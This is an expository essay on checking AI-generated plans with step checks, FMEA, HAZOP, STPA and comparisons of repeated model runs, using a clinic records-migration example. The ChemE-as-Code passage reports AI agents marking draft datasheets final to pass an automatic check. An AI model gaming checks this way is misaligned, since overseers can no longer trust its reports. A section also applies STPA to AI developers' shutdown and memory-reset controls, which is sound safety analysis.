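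*RefineBench* (2025) found a similar pattern across 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by only 1.8% when it reviewed its own answers without guidance, whereas large models given specific feedback reached near-perfect answers within five turns. Someone adapting the kitchen checklist to another field will have to replace the food-safety questions with questions about that field's hazards. Engineers' hazard tables can help them find those hazards.

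### Live feedback made latent failures more common

The kitchen experiment tested ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and sees the result of each action. With this feedback, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Only 10% of its plans were free of errors, compared with 13% without feedback.

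Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback did not reveal latent failures, while replanning added actions that could cause more of them. In their results, irreversible failures rose only from 0.55 to 0.76 per plan, so about three-quarters of the overall increase was in failures that somebody could still have fixed. An audit at the end might have caught many of these.

Agents also underuse their ability to inspect their environment. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), they changed their simulated worlds far more often than they inspected them, and adding a critic did not improve on ReAct.

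A better use of feedback is to look for evidence before acting. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to split a dinner bill. It checks the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. In the paper's method, before any action that changes something, the model predicts the effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one by reading messages or records.

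On the harder tasks in a set of simulated phone and web apps, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 58.4% to 84.7% and GLM-5.3-Flash's from 77.5% to 83.5%. With extended reasoning off, Qwen completed 81.6% of tasks when it wrote down what might be wrong before looking for evidence, and 72.7% when it identified possible problems along the way. When it started by listing what had to be true instead, it completed 76.0%.

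### Business, research and medicine

In a kitchen with written rules, it is unusually easy to predict what an action will do. The same is true of block-stacking puzzles, which Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Having the model check each action's preconditions and work out the resulting state, then revise the plan if it found a fault, raised its accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on the puzzles, even though it had the same complete rules.

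Business software often has rules that an agent can't see. *World of Workflows* (2026) describes a system in which giving an employee more than three pieces of equipment lowers that person's security clearance. A separate rule then takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. An agent that assigns two more items can therefore cause the employee to lose equipment they already had. The agent can't predict this unless it knows both rules, so it has to read the employee's record again after making the assignment.

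Even an entry in a visible form can cause a failure that only shows up later. In a case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer in an accounting program. It filled in a person's name as well as the company's, so the program created an individual customer instead. The program accepted the entry, but the invoices and payment depended on that customer record, so later checks failed.

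*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect such problems from the earlier steps. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair ended in the same action, which broke company policy in one and was harmless in the other. GPT-4o-mini flagged 9% of the violations when it saw only the final action. When it first reconstructed the state from the earlier steps and the relevant records, it flagged 96% and correctly passed 94% of the harmless versions. The 9% is low by design, because the researchers kept only cases in which no single action revealed the violation. The 96% is more impressive, though the model was given the policies.

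Results on research protocols are less encouraging. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave models biology protocols of up to seven steps. About half of the protocols contained errors. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each flagged about 75% of the faulty protocols, but also flagged 43% and 50% of the sound ones. They found just over half of the faulty steps. With so many false alarms, either model could easily fail the break-even rule if it rewrote everything it flagged.

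Shao and colleagues also trained a small model for this work. It found 70% of the faulty steps overall, but only 49% of those that relied on something earlier steps hadn't provided or that was no longer available. State tracking is meant to catch this kind of error, such as deleting the step that stops a labelling reaction before the cells are washed (*LabCompiler*, 2026). Language models planted most of the errors in the *BioPRM* test, and human reviewers didn't check all of them, so natural errors could be easier or harder to find.

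In medicine, the evidence a reviewer sees seems to matter more than whether the review goes step by step. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 faults in agents' work on simulated patient records and had six open models review it. Each model was scored on how much more often it flagged a faulty run than the correct run it came from, with 0 meaning it couldn't tell them apart and 1 meaning it separated them perfectly. When the evidence was the same, switching between an overall verdict, a step-by-step review and a safety checklist changed the score by at most 0.10. Showing the models what the record system had returned, as well as the agent's actions, raised the score by 0.39.

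In 38 of the faulty runs, the agent placed an order without first checking a required laboratory test. The order was unchanged, so the benchmark's usual grader passed all 38 runs. A simple rule-based program caught every one, and the models caught 95% on average. When a precondition is this definite, checking it with a program is better than relying on a model to notice.

### Making hidden faults visible

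Sometimes a step that fails silently can be replaced with one that fails at once. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways for a model to specify a change to a computer file. When the model gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit corrupted 99.1% of files without producing an error. When the model quoted the text to be replaced, a mismatch made the edit fail cleanly. In the cold store, the equivalent would be an alarm that switches itself back on after two hours and sounds if the door is still open.

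Missing steps need separate attention, because a step-by-step check examines only the steps that the plan contains. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, omissions remained the most common error, at 16.1 per 100 of the harder tasks, even though their method reduced them. The end-state audit offers the best chance of finding omissions, provided it also checks whether the plan reached its goal.

An audit that checks only for damage will pass an agent that does nothing. In one condition of *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older software, GPT-5.4 left the monitored records and files in an acceptable state in every run but completed only 3.6% of the tasks. The cold-store audit should therefore confirm not only that the alarm is back on, but also that the curtain is up and the room stays cold at 3 a.m.

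## Using hazard tables: FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

A step-by-step check covers only the steps in the plan and the hazards somebody has thought to list. Engineers look for what it misses by filling in hazard tables. These have a row for every part of a system, or a cell for every way an action could go wrong, and filling an empty cell makes the engineer consider a failure that hadn't come to mind.

Three kinds of hazard table are common. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts and lists how each could fail. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what each step should do and looks for ways it could deviate. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and looks for the decisions and commands that could cause them.

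Suppose a clinic asks a model to plan the move of its prescription records to new software over a weekend, and gets this draft:

1. Export all prescriptions from the old system at 6 p.m. on Friday.
2. Convert them to the new system's format.
3. Import them.
4. Check that both systems hold the same number of prescriptions.
5. Switch off the old system and open on Monday with the new one.

### FMEA: what could fail in each part

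Each row of an FMEA covers a component of a machine or a step in a plan. It lists a failure mode, its effect, its cause and any control that would prevent or catch it. The team then scores severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the controls would probably miss the failure. The scores here are invented for the example.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | S | O | D |
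|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Friday night's prescriptions are missing | A patient goes without a new medicine | The out-of-hours doctor still uses the old system | The count in step 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Convert | Micrograms become milligrams | A patient gets 1,000 times the intended dose | The old system keeps units in a separate field | A pharmacist checks repeat prescriptions | 9 | 2 | 5 |
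| Import | Patients' chosen pharmacies disappear | Staff have to ask again and resend prescriptions | The systems use different pharmacy codes | Receptionists notice some of the blanks | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Switch off | Allergy warnings stay in the old system | A doctor prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient | The export covers only prescriptions | None | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The draft's only check is the prescription count, which would miss the last three failures because the count is right in all of them. A better plan would have a pharmacist compare a sample of full patient records, including allergies, before anyone switches off the old system.

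A model can draft the first five columns. It helps if the model lists the steps and everything they rely on before filling in anything else. Someone who knows the clinic can then correct the list, since the table will also lack failure modes for anything missing from it.

### The flaw in the risk priority number

The traditional way to rank the rows is to multiply the three scores into a risk priority number:

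risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The dose error scores 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, and the missing pharmacies score 3 × 6 × 6 = 108. A team working down the list would therefore fix the missing pharmacies, a minor clerical problem, before the dose error, which could cause a thousandfold overdose.

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, as multiplying the scores assumes. Raising occurrence from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising severity from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. Small disagreements between scorers can also change which row comes first. If the scorer had given the dose error a 6 for detection, the two rows would have tied at 108. With a 7, the dose error would have scored 126 and come first.

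AIAG and VDA, the American and German car-industry bodies, replaced the risk priority number with action-priority tables in their 2019 FMEA handbook. The team looks up its three scores in the tables to get a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity counts most, so the dose error ranks above the missing pharmacies.

The tables set the arithmetic, but the scores entered in them still need to be sensible. A review of the field, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection estimates as a weakness of language models and says people need to validate these estimates.

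### Model ratings against expert ratings

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares model and expert ratings of car hazards, using 3,000 records that certified engineers had written in workshops. All the records concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The engineers rated how often each situation arises, how severe the harm could be, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. A lookup table in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, converts these ratings into a level. The lowest level is QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough, and the others rise from A to D.

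Nine models rated 1,000 test cases, with three similar expert-rated cases as examples for each one. GPT-5.5 chose the right level for 41.5% of the test cases. It also had the best macro-F1, at 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 counts rare levels as much as common ones. A few simple rules, such as giving the top severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

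Telling the models to write out their reasoning first made them miss more of the real risks. Across all nine models, the share of cases at levels A to C that they rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet several models became more accurate, including Qwen3.5-122B, which improved from 23.7% to 53.3%. This is probably because QM is the most common right answer, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often. Anyone who compared the two prompts on accuracy alone could easily have picked the more dangerous one.

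A lookup table can also magnify a single bad rating. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h and someone was crossing the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought a driver could easily avoid the collision. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings as the engineers but rated the collision as very hard to avoid, which moved the level from B to D.

These results cover one type of malfunction and use expert judgement as the reference rather than accident data. They are still a good reason to have people fill in the scores, though a model can suggest what evidence each score would need.

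### Worked examples supply missing knowledge

Models have also done better at filling in FMEA rows when they had tables for similar equipment to work from. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) used 714 expert-written FMEAs of industrial equipment and kept 72 of them for testing. The models are now obsolete, but the comparison between prompts is still useful. In one test, a model read an expert's description of a machine and its components, then listed where the machine could fail. These are the results for Llama 2:

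| Examples in the prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| One, chosen at random | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| Similar equipment | 55.9% | 59.7% |

The random example showed the model the format but hardly helped, so most of the improvement must have come from the content of the similar examples.

Lynch and colleagues conclude that models can correctly generate over half of an FMEA's key content, but they tested only two of the six sections in their FMEA format, and the result is for the best model on each. The failure-location test also gave the models the experts' list of components. When the models had to list the components themselves, the best one found 57.3%. A system working from its own list might find only about a third of the failure locations if it also misses the failures on components it leaves out.

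A current model probably has more information about pumps than Llama 2 had, but it won't have any about what went wrong when a neighbouring clinic moved its records. It therefore helps to include that clinic's problem log in the request.

### HAZOP: guide words for each step

In a HAZOP, the team divides a process into sections called nodes and states what should happen in each. They then go through a fixed list of guide words, each suggesting a way the process could depart from that intention. For the import step, the intention is that every prescription arrives once, complete, before Monday morning.

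| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No prescriptions arrive | The new system rejects the file |
| More | Some prescriptions arrive twice | Someone restarts an import that has stalled |
| Less | Long instructions lose their endings | The new text field is shorter |
| Reverse | Blank fields overwrite the old records | The systems synchronise in the wrong direction |
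| Late | Patients arrive before their records do | The import takes three days |

For each departure, the team records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. Here, using the guide word "less", the team finds a hazard that the FMEA rows missed. The instruction "Take one tablet daily, but stop if your pulse falls below 60" could lose its second half, and the count would still match.

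Guide words suit a model well because each one is a small, specific question. Some guide words make no sense for some parameters (it is hard to say what "reverse" means for a count), so the prompt should let the model write "not applicable" with a reason. Otherwise it will probably invent something. Running a whole study without people is harder, and *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, 2026) calls for better prompts, specialised training and stronger reasoning to make such studies more reliable.

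### STPA: accidents in which every part works

In the clinic, the allergy warnings could be lost even if the export produced exactly the file it was designed to produce, the count matched, and the manager followed the plan. STPA, which researchers at MIT developed, covers accidents like this as well as ones caused by broken parts. It has four stages.

1. Define the losses and hazards. One loss is harm to a patient from a medicine. A hazard that could lead to it is a doctor prescribing without seeing the patient's allergies.
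2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. The practice manager orders the switch-off, and the feedback is the count.
3. Find the unsafe control actions by considering four ways in which each command could cause a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the manager might see matching counts and believe that everything has moved.

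The third stage looks like this for the order to switch off the old system:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The old system stays on, and doctors update two different sets of records |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The manager orders the switch-off while the allergy warnings are only in the old system |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The switch-off comes on Saturday, before the out-of-hours doctor can use the new system |
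| Too long or too short | The old system stays off after the new one has crashed |

STPA tables grow quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Considering four types of unsafe action for each control action produces 80 entries, and considering four kinds of loss scenario for each entry produces 320 scenarios. Working through them is tedious for a team, so handing stages 3 and 4 to a model is attractive.

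Early attempts at this weren't promising. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggested that ChatGPT might be inadequate for STPA without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) still found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini worked alone.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues kept people in charge of the first two stages of STPA. They gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful, and the other correct but useless.

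The second result is too high. The list of hazards came from a handbook chapter and included some for other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 concerned hazards like these. The reviewers rated all 22 useful, even one about a satellite communication error, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Without those 22, the total is 27 out of 50. The study measured only whether the entries were right, not how many hazards the model missed. GPT-4o may also have seen the handbook in training.

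In a smaller test in the same study, the model judged which of 75 pairs of hazards and losses belonged together. It found every link in the handbook and suggested some extra ones. At least one of those looks like a real omission by the experts, who hadn't connected unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient with injury to "a patient or nonpatient". This suggests that a model can also be used to look for missing links in a table that people have already written, which takes little effort.

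### Making the model fill every cell

A model that writes a list can stop whenever the list looks long enough. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* by having ordinary software create the cells to be filled. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. For every control action, the software then creates four cells, one for each type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each cell or explain why that type doesn't apply. The software also creates a cell for a safety constraint to match each unsafe action, and flags vague words such as "adequate" in the result.

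*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a method that divides the work similarly. A model identifies the sensors, controllers and actuators, and the method then enumerates every path along which an unsafe action could spread. It follows one path at a time to keep the number of paths manageable, although a real fault can affect several components at once.

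An analysis can fill every slot and still be incomplete, because the slots cover only the control actions the model included in the control structure. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on the same three systems: an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. At four slots per control action, those averages imply about 11 control actions for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. The longer analysis may contain repetition, but both models filled all their slots, so a reader who had only the shorter analysis would see no gaps.

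In the study's main experiment, the tool analysed a description of its own design. Tetteh and colleagues had written 29 principles for such tools, 21 about the content of an analysis and 8 about its management, such as logging every call to a model. They used a keyword search to look for these principles in the hazards and constraints the tool wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the content principles and all 8 management principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered 12 content principles and 3 management principles.

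Tetteh and colleagues describe this as the models recovering the principles from the tool's design, but the models had the same principles in their instructions. A run without those instructions gives better evidence. The weaker pair covered 6 of the 8 management principles in that run, more than it did with the instructions. Over three repeats, it averaged 4.7 without the instructions and 3.0 with them. So some of these hazards do follow from the design, but the study doesn't report the stronger pair's score without the instructions.

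The other experiment used 20 requests written to tempt the tool into bad practice, such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of unsafe action. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.03 with no principles, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 content principles. Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones, as they did when researchers asked people to consider the opposite. No safety engineers scored the answers independently, so the experiment shows that the tool followed its designers' rules, but not that it found more real hazards.

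### STPA applied to AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a company that develops advanced AI and lets an AI agent work with its confidential code. Such companies usually identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, according to their published safety frameworks. These approaches can easily concentrate on what the model might do, while STPA also covers the people and procedures around it.

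One unsafe control action was a late order to shut the system down. The analysis traced this to pressure to finish urgent research, a security team without the authority to overrule research managers, and an underestimate of the damage from a leak. Another was a memory reset that doesn't work. An ordinary software bug could cause this, and nobody would know, because the system had no check that the reset had succeeded.

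Mylius compared the results with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, which wasn't meant to be exhaustive. No second team spent the same time brainstorming, so the comparison can't show that the structure made the difference. Mylius doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed these causes. The paper also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Fixing those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is encouraging, but it was made in hindsight.

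Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer. They rejected FMEA because it concentrates on failures of individual components, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose. Working from public documents, they recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. They found no named person or team responsible for four important actions, including pausing or restricting a deployment, although the documents specified who could expand one. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them.

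The clinic's plan has the same gap. It calls for someone to switch the old system off but doesn't specify who can order it back on. A reviewer with a list of the plan's commands and their opposites can find this gap in a few minutes.

Carlucci and colleagues also warn that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. So for a high-stakes plan, it makes sense for two people to draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before a model fills in the rest of the analysis.

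### Objections to a written safety argument

Some industries require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A defeater is an argument or piece of evidence that undermines one of these claims. In early tests on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) found that language models could produce both known defeaters and plausible new ones.

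It is harder to tell which objections are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined 171 model-written objections to two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two experts had scored three parts of each objection from 0 to 2: what the flaw is, where it occurs in the argument, and why it matters.

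A good example from the CERN set is that the argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. It names the affected claim, and an engineer could check whether there is a backup. A weaker example is that it's uncertain how well the cruise control's radar and machine learning work, which someone could say about almost any car.

The experts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

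κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the "why" part of the cruise-control objections, the experts gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, chance would produce about 57% agreement, so kappa is −0.02. Kappa for the other five comparisons ranged from 0.15 to 0.44. Both experts gave most of the reasons full marks, which lowers kappa because two people who nearly always give a 2 will often agree by chance. Even so, the scores don't reliably separate good reasons from bad ones.

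Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the scoring, and it achieved an average F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84. Because the software learned from objections that the two experts had agreed on, it can apply their standard more consistently, but it can't determine whether an objection is true of the system.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) looked for scientific support for using models in this kind of work at NASA. By Mylius's account, it concluded that people should treat this use as experimental until research shows that it is valid. Asking a model for objections is still low-risk if they only go onto a list for checking. The three-part format helps because it makes vague objections easy to spot. In the clinic, the model's output could include the objection that matching counts don't show that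 patients' allergy records have moved (what). This undermines the claim that the old system is safe to switch off (where), because the count covers only prescriptions (why).

### A full table can still miss the hazard

None of these methods can examine a part that isn't in the table. For example, in one *SAFARI* case, the experts described a car that gained power unexpectedly "on a downhill urban road", while the model put it on a straight one. Wu and colleagues count this as context that the model left out. But the printed scenario gives only an urban road, two speeds and a distance, so the model may never have been told about the slope. It was given the distance, 33 metres, and left that out too. Across the whole test, most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for matching the experts' account of how the accident would unfold was 0.2 out of 1.

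Tetteh and colleagues directly tested how the description affects the analysis, using three versions of their tool's design that all contained the same components. The 66-word version left out the feature that compares answers from several models, and the resulting analysis contained no hazard involving that feature. That analysis included 4 of the 8 management principles, compared with 3 for the 227-word original and all 8 for a 490-word version. These counts are less clear evidence than the missing hazard, because they don't rise steadily with length and the longest description also led to the longest analysis, which gives a keyword search more to find.

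Readers are unlikely to notice such gaps, just as people looking at a fault tree didn't notice its missing branches. Gaps may be even harder to notice in a table than in a paragraph, because a full grid looks finished. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) reports on AI agents that designed an ammonia plant and wrote a HAZOP for it. The HAZOP has 16 nodes, 67 deviations, 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions, with risk ratings based on an assumed scale. No HAZOP team had met, and no person had accepted any of the ratings.

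The project labels every HAZOP entry as proposed by an agent, which is worth copying, but such labels can easily fail. Under the project's rules, an equipment datasheet should stay a draft until somebody had checked it, but a reviewer found that the datasheets had been marked final to get them past an automatic check. A column naming who checked each row would be harder to fill in by accident, and readers could see at once which rows nobody has checked.

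It also helps to spend time on the description before asking for a table. Suppose the clinic prints a medication list from the old system every Monday and sends it to a nearby care home. If the plan doesn't mention this list, the model's table will have no row for it, whichever guide words are used. The receptionist who sends the list could mention it if somebody asked each member of staff what they use the old system for.

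## Using repeated runs, other models and assigned critics

A hazard table from a single model run may omit hazards that a second run would list. The second run might also recommend the same plan for reasons that contradict the first run's. Comparing several runs is the easiest way to get another assessment, but it can't reveal a fault that every run shares.

### The questions that divide a model's runs

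*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a "crux" as a factual question that a model's runs answer differently and whose answer could have changed their conclusion. Suppose the clinic asks for its plan twice. One plan switches off the old system on Sunday night and assumes the supplier can restore it within an hour. The other leaves it on for a month and assumes restoring it would take days. The restoration time is a crux, and the clinic can settle it by phoning the supplier. A reader who saw only the first plan might not have noticed the assumption.

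Asking a model for its cruxes in advance would take less work than comparing runs. To test whether this works, Reber and colleagues had models forecast 59 games in the American college basketball tournament and 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, including whether the airline Frontier would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. The models did nine runs per game, using scouting reports written beforehand. They did 30 runs per Metaculus event (one went missing), with separate web searches for each run.

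They then collected cruxes in three ways. In the first, a model predicted which questions the runs would answer differently, without seeing any of the runs. In the second, a model read one finished run and listed the facts its forecast depended on. In the third, a model compared the nine runs two at a time, 36 pairs in all, and listed the factual questions on which each pair differed.

The predictions tended to be vaguer than the actual disagreements. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model predicted that runs would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but one actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Of the predicted basketball questions, 32% included a specific value, compared with 91% of those found by comparing runs.

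### Reading the overlap against a relabelling baseline

To compare two lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 questions from each and pooled them. Software then grouped questions that the same evidence would settle. The overlap is the share of groups containing questions from both lists.

A low overlap doesn't prove that the lists differ, because a question that resembles no other forms a group of one, which can't be shared. The researchers therefore kept the groups as they were, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "found" among the questions, and measured the overlap again. With 25 questions from each list, the chance that a group of c questions gets both labels is

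p = 1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The chance is 0 for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 77% for a group of three. The baseline is the average over all the groups.

This baseline is the score that two lists drawn from the same source would get, so it is closer to a good score than to the minimum any prediction should achieve. A result far below it means that the predicted questions mostly grouped with each other, and so did the questions that actually divided the runs.

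| Questions compared with those from many runs | Forecasts | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Predicted in advance | 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Taken from one run | 59 basketball games | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Taken from one run | 15 Metaculus events | 48.5% | 44.0% |

(One run yields only about 12 questions per game or 6 per event, which is part of why the baselines differ.)

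The predictions fell below their own baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Vague wording explains only part of this. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions about the basketball games, the gap shrank from about 25 points to 16, but only because the baseline fell while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

One of the eleven prompts behind the Metaculus predictions was a premortem, which told the model to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong. Reber and colleagues pooled its questions with the rest, so the results don't show how well the premortem would have worked alone. But even with a premortem included, the set of prompts could not replace looking at real runs. The models also predicted disagreements among their own runs at most slightly better than those among another model's.

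Reading one run worked much better than asking in advance. On the basketball games, though, the questions it produced covered only 28.6% of those found across many runs, less than the 37.8% that a random selection of the same size would have covered.

### How far the result reaches

Two basketball runs produced about 4 distinct questions, and nine produced 28. On average, five of the nine runs gave 61% of the 28, and seven gave 83%. Five is 56% of nine, so the number of distinct questions was still growing almost in proportion to the number of runs. More runs would probably have found more, so the 61% is only a share of what nine runs found. On Metaculus, the number levelled off at about five, perhaps because the software put those questions into much larger groups.

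The models were mostly small. GPT-5.4 nano did all three jobs for the basketball games, and three open models gave results in the same direction. On Metaculus, the predicting model never saw the web pages that the runs found, so it could hardly have predicted disagreements about them. A second set of predictions changed the size of the Metaculus gap by about ten points but not its direction, so the size is uncertain.

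More importantly for a reviewer, a question that the runs answer differently may not point to a failure mode. The number of turnovers in an earlier game is a recorded fact that may barely affect who wins the next one, but the study gives every question equal weight. Some disagreements may exist only because one scouting report included a fact that another left out. And if every run omits the clinic's allergy warnings, comparing the runs won't reveal the omission.

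Forecasts also end in a number, which makes disagreement easy to define. Reber and colleagues leave open how to find the cruxes of plans and reports, and they haven't tested whether the cruxes help people decide.

### Comparing runs of a plan

This procedure adapts their method to a plan.

1. Send the same neutral request in at least five new conversations, with any memory feature switched off. Keep every answer, including odd ones.
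2. Paste two of the answers into another new conversation and ask where they rely on different facts. Repeat this for the other pairs. Five runs make ten pairs.
3. Merge questions that the same evidence would settle.
4. Drop any question whose answer wouldn't change the plan.
5. Find the remaining answers in a document, by measurement or from someone who knows. Start with the questions where a wrong assumption would do the most harm.
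6. Separately, list every step and hazard that appears in some runs but not others, and check those too.

For the second step, the prompt might read:

> Here are two plans for the same task. List the factual questions on which they assume different answers, even if they recommend the same thing. Write each as a neutral yes-or-no question that someone could check, and give the answer each plan assumes. Don't say which plan is better.

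With many runs, it is quicker to have the model list each answer's assumptions separately and then pool the lists. In the basketball test, this method came within three points of the baseline and took 9 readings per game instead of 36 comparisons. The comparisons cost only an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game, so a clinic's main expense would be staff time on steps 4 to 6.

A majority vote across runs makes the more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. With two possible answers and five independent runs, the majority is right 68% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Even if four runs out of five assume that the supplier can restore the old system in an hour, someone should still phone the supplier to check.

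### Why another model may repeat the mistake

Different models make some of the same mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same public text and some share a base model. A second model may therefore miss a fault that appears in every run of the first.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some agreement above 33% is expected, since some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

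A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Shared errors also limit how much a vote among models can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

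For forecasts, it is possible to calculate how much averaging helps. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, their average keeps this share of one forecaster's error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, averaging three models leaves 85% of the error variance, and adding more equally correlated models would never bring it below 77%. Averaging three people at a correlation of 0.2 leaves 47%. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and because an unforeseeable event pushes everyone's errors in the same direction.

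### Nine models on the same cancer decisions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, asked how many cancer treatment decisions all the models in a group would get wrong. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,586 questions based on American cancer guidelines and 419 based on published case reports. A program scored the answers.

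All nine models got the same 42.1% of the questions wrong. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 34.2% correctly. Adding a second model raised the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly to 45.3%, and a third raised it to 50.7%. The other six together added only 7.2 points. A real reviewer would benefit less, because these figures assume that somebody can always recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

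The 42.1% figure combines 35.7% of the guideline questions with 66.4% of the case questions. A case answer counted as right only if it matched what the doctors in the case report had done. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could disagree with them and still give reasonable advice. The guideline figure is therefore more useful. Judging by the models' individual scores, all nine would have failed only about 4% of the guideline questions if their failures had been independent.

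Two oncologists audited 80 of the 845 unsolved questions and agreed that the reference answer was wrong in only two. The total could still be too high if the scorer had even a small tendency to mark good answers as partial. All nine models got partial credit on 481 of the questions, and a question is truly unsolved only if the scorer was right to deny full credit to all nine answers.

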